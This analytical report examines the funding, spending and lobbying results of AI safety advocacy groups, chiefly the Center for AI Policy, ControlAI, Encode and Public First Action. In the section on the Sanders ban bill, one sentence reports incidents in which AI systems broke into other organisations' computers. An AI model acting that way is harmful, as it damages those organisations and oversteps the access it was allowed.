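The only published figure comes from an August 2025 copy of Manifund's *Biosecurity* page, which lists the Center's project with $100 of its $400,000 goal. In December the project was still waiting for a signed grant agreement, and the Center's balance on Manifund was zero.

Green-Lowe had mainly asked people to give through the Center's website, which accepted up to $10,000 per gift, or to contact him about larger sums. There is no public total for those donations, but they were not enough to keep the Center open. The Center would have needed 160 donors giving $10,000 each to cover one year's minimum budget, and it had raised only $7,000 from small gifts in the previous year.

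The Center had little time to build such a base. It had no fundraiser until October 2024, and until then Green-Lowe wrote the applications himself while managing the staff and editing legislation. It had also told its readers that it wasn't asking for a moratorium, so it was less likely than PauseAI US to find a donor like Greg Colbourn.

### Why donors stopped giving

Tristan Williams gave more weight to the Center's own mistakes after several people familiar with the funding world told him those mistakes were the main reason it ran out of money. His account is useful because it goes against his interest as a former employee who wanted more money for advocacy. But he doesn't name those people, and some of them may have been defending their own decisions not to fund the Center.

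The mistake they mentioned most was hiring too quickly. Some employees didn't suit their jobs, and the Center lacked certain skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped but left some people in the wrong roles. This fits Green-Lowe's description of 2024, when he was short of candidates and had more money than he could spend. The hiring also worsened the later shortage of money, because salaries were almost the whole budget.

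Williams also describes disagreement about how to pursue the Center's mission, which contributed to the early departure of two founding team members. Green-Lowe later suggested that Larsen's exit might have affected donors. SFF still recommended $288,000 several months after Larsen left, but his exit may have mattered more to private donors who had backed the founders after a short call and knew little else about the organisation.

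That would also explain how quickly the Center's reputation fell. Someone who gives $100,000 after half an hour has mostly relied on what other people think, and can change their mind just as quickly when those people do. AI safety has few funders, and they talk to each other, so eight refusals may reflect two or three unfavourable opinions that spread, as Green-Lowe's remark about third parties suggests. Nobody would tell him what the criticisms were, so he could not answer them.

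Open Philanthropy had funded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and in 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended far more for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund than for the Center for AI Policy. This counts against the other explanation, that funders held all advocacy groups to too high a standard, although some funders did tell Green-Lowe that they had lost faith in politics. Some may still have disliked lobbying for a law as strict as the one the Center for AI Policy wanted.

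At least one major donor had a method that could lead to that result. The donor estimated how much good a group's proposed laws would do if they passed, and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe didn't see why this counted against the Center, whose bill was less likely to pass than most but would do much more good. Whether it did depends on how unlikely the bill was to pass. Suppose a modest bill is worth 10 units and has a 10% chance of passing, for an expected value of 1. A strict bill worth 200 units has an expected value of 2 if its chance is 1%, but only 0.4 if its chance is 0.2%. Nobody can confidently tell such small chances apart, so a donor's view of the Center would depend mostly on a guess. A donor who looked only at how far the bill had got would score it near zero, since nobody in Congress had introduced it.

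The strict bill also left the Center with few natural supporters. Donors who wanted a law that could pass soon could fund Americans for Responsible Innovation, and those who wanted a halt could fund the PauseAI groups. The Center appealed to Green-Lowe partly because it stood between them, as he thought hardly anyone else would openly ask Congress for mandatory safety rules.

The Center's own conduct probably explains the refusals better than a general bias against strict proposals does, because other lobbying groups kept their funders. Such a bias may still have made the Center's mistakes harder to forgive. Donors seem to have concluded that the Center was achieving too little, not that it was damaging its cause, as its founders had feared in 2023. None of the people Williams consulted argued that it had done more harm than good.

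### What remained

The Center for AI Policy kept working until close to the end. A report on AI agents on its website is dated 22 May 2025, about a week before Green-Lowe expected to lay off the staff. The site was still online in April 2026, including an unfinished FAQ page with Latin placeholder text.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* entry, the group kept running its legislation review service and the Policy Advocacy Network. The network linked student AI safety groups at 25 colleges and could plausibly survive on volunteers. The wiki's own fact check rates the entry "unverifiable", and there is no other public evidence that either activity continued.

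Williams compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a replacement, and several people told him they would welcome a new group. He thought no remaining advocacy group was developing a federal bill strong enough to reduce the risk substantially. AIPN lobbied Congress for proposals it considered politically realistic, and the Secure AI Project worked on state laws. Williams decided to donate to the Secure AI Project and also set aside some of his own money to help start future advocacy groups. By October 2026, no organisation had publicly presented itself as the Center's successor.

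## ControlAI and Encode, whose budgets grew

ControlAI was expanding while the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, though both groups paid staff to brief legislators one at a time. ControlAI started in Britain with junior employees, who ended each meeting by asking only for a signature on a four-sentence statement. By spring 2026 it had briefed lawmakers in four countries and was asking donors for $50 million a year, about 30 times the Center's minimum budget.

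### From Conjecture to Westminster and Washington

ControlAI has close ties to Conjecture, an AI company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. Leahy now directs ControlAI's American operation, and Alfour co-wrote the $50 million proposal. These ties don't show that Conjecture funded ControlAI.

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023, and it ran three campaigns before mid-2024, including one against deepfakes. At the end of 2024 it narrowed its work to the risk that superintelligence will cause human extinction. It now considers it a failure when its staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. ControlAI argues in its funding proposal that environmental groups achieved too little because they took up every cause their supporters liked.

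The narrower focus also changed what ControlAI spends money on. It began cold-contacting British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no connections in Parliament, then sent one employee each to Canada, Germany and the United States to do the same.

### What ControlAI discloses about its money

The most precise official figure comes from the German parliament's lobby register, which has listed ControlAI's Washington organisation since January 2026. The organisation received between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts from February to December 2025 (Bundestag, 2026). The register gives the same range for a single donor, Secure Future Research, which therefore gave about 92% or more of the total. It attached no conditions to the money. The entry doesn't list Secure Future Research's own funders.

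That income is less than the $160,000 a year, including overheads, that the Center for AI Policy budgeted for each employee, and ControlAI had between nine and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026. Most of its money must have gone through the British company, which can file accounts without publishing its income. At the Center's cost per employee, ControlAI would have spent $1.4 million to $2.4 million a year before advertising, though junior staff in Britain probably cost less.

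Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, lists Jaan Tallinn as a backer of ControlAI. ControlAI isn't in SFF's published grant lists, so it is unclear how he gave or how much.

ControlAI discloses much more about its results than about its finances. Its proposal for $50 million a year omits its current spending, cash reserves and donors. A large donor could presumably get this information by asking. Everyone else has to rely on the number of staff and countries, which is reasonable evidence that the budget grew but doesn't show the total.

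### What the method costs

ControlAI models its work on a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people pass from each step to the next. A lawmaker receives an unsolicited invitation, attends a briefing, signs the statement, speaks about the risk in public and then acts in parliament. Because ControlAI counts the lawmakers at each step, a manager can give a new graduate the job of raising one of those counts.

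*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, has the best data on the British funnel. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. About three advisers had worked on the briefings for 16 months, or four years of work between them, which comes to about 31 signatures per adviser per year. Assuming an adviser costs £70,000 a year with overheads, each signature cost about £2,200, so a single large individual donor could pay for dozens.

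Not all the signatures came from briefings, however. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the lawmakers who hadn't already signed did so after a meeting, which accounts for roughly 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come by email or before a meeting, unless ControlAI held far more than 160 meetings.

British subscribers have used a tool on ControlAI's website to send their representatives more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimate that these led directly to only five to ten of the signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made some lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting, which would matter more than those signatures.

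By spring 2026 about 30,000 people had sent over 200,000 messages, almost seven each, mostly to American lawmakers. ControlAI had 180,000 subscribers, and when it asked them to contact a lawmaker, about 2% did, or about 3,600 people per appeal. The main expense is finding subscribers, since another appeal costs almost nothing once the software and the list exist.

ControlAI does this through advertising, journalists and online video creators. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), which Miotti posted under his first name, counts 18 articles that resulted from ControlAI's work by January 2026, and 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. ControlAI paid some of the creators, though it doesn't say how much, and others worked for free. A channel's subscriber count can be far higher than the number of people who watched a given video.

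People had seen ControlAI's material about 200 million times. YouTube ads cost about $9 per thousand views on average, so 200 million paid views would cost $1.8 million. ControlAI probably spent less, because some of its views were unpaid. Even half of the $1.8 million would pay for several more advisers.

### The British supporters

The claim that over 100 British lawmakers support the campaign is easy to check in one respect, because ControlAI publishes names, including those of Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. A politician listed by mistake would have reason to complain. Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that the campaign had passed 100 supporters, using a number that came from ControlAI.

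ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. It doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence, so a lawmaker could sign it and be satisfied with mandatory testing. At most 21 of the British lawmakers ControlAI had briefed had gone further, since it had recorded 21 public declarations from them that mentioned extinction or preventing superintelligence.

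Of the 125 signatories, 93 sit in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belong to devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament. This breakdown matters for lgonza and the co-author's comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which places ControlAI at or near the top for speed. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, and about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign.

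All of the People's Pledge supporters were MPs, though. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year, so the People's Pledge recruited them about two and a half times as fast. But the People's Pledge also had a sympathetic press, a wealthy chairman and a public that already favoured a referendum, while hardly any politician had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started. ControlAI's record is still impressive for three advisers, but it isn't clearly the fastest.

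The House of Lords has also held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons hadn't considered it by the time of lgonza's assessment in May.

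ControlAI has had about one recorded meeting with the ministers who would have to write a law, while AI companies and their allies had at least 530 over roughly the same period. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office and presented a draft bill there, but the government hasn't adopted the bill.

### The American bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is much closer to what ControlAI wants than the British statement is. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, according to the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando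 Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

Reports disagree about when the bill appeared. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September, while Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) date the unveiling to 23 September. By 8 September, Perrigo (2026) had already written about bills in the US and the UK in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders may have announced his bill early in the month and published the final version later, or Perrigo may have meant another bill. Until that is settled, it is safer to call the Sanders bill one of the first of its kind than the first.

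ControlAI's part in it is also uncertain. The group says it has written draft bills for both countries, and it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. The sponsors' press release doesn't mention ControlAI, but this is weak evidence against its influence because politicians seldom credit the people who lobbied them. However, many other things pushed Sanders in the same direction that summer, above all the incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. His office cited those incidents as the reason for the bill.

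The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in which it was introduced. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, an article on a news aggregator, that it was still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. He also reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Donors can reasonably treat the bill as a sign that some legislators will now put their names to a ban, but it is weak evidence of how many would vote for one.

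### The proposal for $50 million a year

In April 2026, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, explained how ControlAI would spend a much larger budget. They think the main obstacle to an international ban is that politicians and voters have never heard a plain account of the danger. If so, the remedy is to repeat the British campaign in more countries and advertise heavily to the public.

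| Work | At $50 million a year | At $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing the US government | About 18 people for Congress, and six for state legislatures | Two to three times as many, with strong existing contacts |
| Briefing other governments | Over three times the current UK effort, with the current UK effort copied in every other G7 country and the EU | Presence in many more countries |
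| Advertising | $16 million for advertising space and a team of about six | Enough to reach every American at least a dozen times, with a team of about 20 |
| Journalists, academics and religious leaders | One team for the English-speaking world | A separate team for each important group, in more regions |

The money would also pay for lawyers to draft bills, organisers to support local groups, and higher salaries, up to about $350,000 for senior staff. The $50 million figure is given as a very rough estimate, with a possible range of $30 million to $80 million.

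Some of the plan's smaller estimates look optimistic when compared with ControlAI's record. The authors expect 18 people to have enough time to meet every member of Congress within three to six months. ControlAI's one American employee, joined by a second near the end, had personally met 18 members in five months. At that pace, 18 people would need about eight months to meet all 535, and the members who agree to meet first are presumably the most interested. (Lgonza's assessment gives nine months for the same 18 meetings, which would make the pace slower still.)

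The advertising figures are harder to follow because it is unclear whether $16 million is the total or only the American share. The authors expect about 2 billion views in the United States and say 60% of the advertising money would go there. If $16 million is the total, the American share is $9.6 million, which buys about 1.1 billion views at the average price. If $16 million is only the American share, the total is about $27 million, more than half of the whole budget. The authors' rule of thumb is that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. Two billion views would come to only about seven or eight per American adult, so they plan to concentrate on a smaller part of the population.

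ControlAI also hopes to have 2 million supporters within a year, and assumes that the share who respond to an appeal won't fall from the current 2% to 0.2%. At 2%, each appeal would produce 40,000 responses, but at 0.2% it would produce 4,000, barely more than ControlAI gets from its existing list.

### The estimated chance of a ban

The authors put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million a year. If both estimates were right, each dollar of the first $50 million would raise the chance of a ban by four and a half times as much, on average, as each dollar after that.

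In a footnote, they admit that the probabilities come "mostly by gut feeling". They name six conditions for success:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its more detailed estimates, such as the number of views per dollar, hold up.
3. The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if it takes more than a year.
4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most important political issues in the US and two or three other major countries.
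5. The governments that support a ban understand the danger well enough to pursue a measure that works.
6. The major powers join, or the countries that join are strong enough to deter the rest.

For all six conditions to have a 10% chance of holding together, each needs an average chance of about 68%, given that the earlier ones have held. If the average is 50%, the combined chance is 1.6%. The fourth and sixth conditions seem especially demanding. The United States and China have not yet come close to a binding treaty on any AI issue, and ControlAI would have to help produce one in "the next few years".

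The estimate drew more criticism than anything else in the proposal. The original title promised a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year, and one reader called this clickbait because only a footnote supported it. The reader found no argument for 30% over 3% or 0.003%, and wanted evidence that the authors could forecast well, such as earlier annual reports that accurately predicted costs and results. Others thought this was unfair because people worried about AI routinely express their confidence in rough probabilities.

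One of the authors replied that two of them had guessed separately and both arrived at about 10% and 30%. He had first tried multiplying the chances of passing each barrier, but stopped because adding barriers can push such an estimate arbitrarily low. He argued that any forecast of public opinion ultimately depends on guesswork. The authors then changed the title.

Agreement between two people who work on the same plan is weak support for it. But the critics' request also suggests a better way to judge ControlAI. Since nobody can test a 10% chance of a treaty, ControlAI could publish its spending along with forecasts of how many supporters, meetings and public declarations it expects to get for the money. Anyone could check those forecasts after a year.

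### Objections to the plan itself

Some readers worried that the campaign could backfire. One pointed out that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all heard warnings about AI and responded by building it, and said a government that came to believe AI could be a superweapon might do the same. The reader thought only a mass movement able to overrule the people in power could be trusted to stop this.

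ControlAI answered that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research, so those three had only done what they would have done anyway. Democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution if enough of them understand that nobody can control superintelligence. This may be true of a parliament, but defence ministries make some of the decisions in secret, and the same governments that limited nuclear weapons had first raced to build them. Stressing the risk of extinction, as ControlAI does, can't remove the danger of a race, but it probably reduces it compared with telling officials only that AI is powerful.

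Another reader thought at least 90% of ControlAI's growth should be in the United States, because American politicians and voters take little notice of laws elsewhere. ControlAI replied that a treaty needs several countries to promote it and that two or three determined middle powers could start the process. Its strongest results so far come from countries where lawmakers are easier to reach. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed. A donor has to weigh inexpensive successes like this against the greater value of a success in Washington.

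ControlAI's American results are respectable for such a small team. With little more than one person, it reached over 90 congressional offices, which is about 18 a month if it took five months, or ten if it took nine. The Center for AI Policy's two lobbyists averaged about 18 meetings a month. ControlAI expects later employees to do at least as well as the first, because they inherit tested materials and a list of supporters. Hiring 18 of them quickly could still go wrong, as rapid hiring did at the Center, where expanding to a staff of ten was too much.

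ControlAI invites individuals to get in touch about gifts of $100,000 or more and says it isn't set up to receive smaller ones. A reader suggested that it instead raise $10 to $20 a month from hundreds of thousands of people, which would also make it more democratic. It currently has far too few active supporters to do this. If the 2% of subscribers who answer its appeals each gave $15 a month, they would provide about $650,000 a year, or 1.3% of $50 million.

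But $650,000 would pay for several advisers and continue if a major funder withdrew. Without small donors, ControlAI would need 500 gifts of $100,000 a year, or much larger gifts from a few people. Gifts to it aren't tax-deductible in either country, which further reduces the number of potential donors. ControlAI would therefore probably still rely heavily on a small number of donors at any budget the proposal describes.

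The amount the proposal has raised is not public. The German register entry was last changed in November 2026 but still covers only 2025. Its next annual update should show how much the Washington organisation received in 2026, though gifts to the British company would still not be public.

### Encode

Encode has grown on much smaller sums by working for bills with a realistic chance of passing. It began in 2020 with a campaign against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure, rejected by voters, that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often calculated by an algorithm. Its early members were mostly students, who needed little money. The group moved from algorithmic bias to frontier models as those models improved.

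Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. After the governor vetoed it, Encode worked on SB 53, which became law in 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits, as SB 1047 would have, or let a regulator stop a release. Encode helped win a law by accepting less than it first asked for, while the Center for AI Policy stuck with a stricter bill that nobody in Congress introduced.

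SFF's recommended grant to Encode rose about tenfold between 2024 and 2025, to $516,000. At the Center's annual cost of $160,000 per employee, the grant would pay for Encode's three full-time staff for almost 13 months.

This makes Encode financially stronger than it was in 2024, but more dependent on one large grant. If SFF gives less next time, Encode can't easily make up the difference with small gifts from the students and recent graduates who do much of its volunteer work. Its tax return for 2025 should show how much income it had from other sources.

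Encode's small staff is less of a handicap than it would be for ControlAI, whose plan requires progress in several of the world's most powerful countries at once. Encode can concentrate on a few bills in one legislature at a time, and other groups co-sponsor those bills and share the lobbying.

### Public First Action

Both groups are far smaller than Public First Action, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. In June 2026 it claimed to have raised over $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. That is about 90 times what SFF recommended for all seven campaign groups in its 2024 and 2025 rounds.

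Anthropic gave $20 million, up to a quarter of the total. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the company hadn't given more since. The article doesn't name the other donors, and a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to make them public.

Public First Action wants safety measures, transparency and stronger oversight. These demands overlap with Encode's but fall far short of a pause, which would stop Anthropic from developing its next model. Anthropic can support rules that also bind its competitors without accepting a halt to its main business. A donor who wants a ban on superintelligence would therefore get little direct help from Public First Action, however much it raises.

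The money isn't meant for the campaign groups either. Public First Action works with three political action committees (one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both), which spend money on elections. It could make grants to other nonprofits, but there is no public record of a grant to any of the seven groups.

Its success may still help ControlAI and Encode. Much of the money goes to countering spending by political funds that oppose AI regulation, and a legislator who wins despite that spending is more likely to sponsor the next bill. Encode stands to gain most, since its bills resemble what these candidates already support. ControlAI could also gain if the candidates become willing to consider stricter measures.

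ControlAI and Public First Action are most likely to compete for donors who can give $100,000 or more without a tax deduction. ControlAI is asking these people for money, and in an election year Public First Action can offer them a visible opponent and a result by November. Some of Public First Action's supporters would never have funded a campaign to ban superintelligence, so ControlAI loses nothing when they give. Others would have given to ControlAI, so the $100,000 they spend on a congressional race is money it can't spend on briefings.
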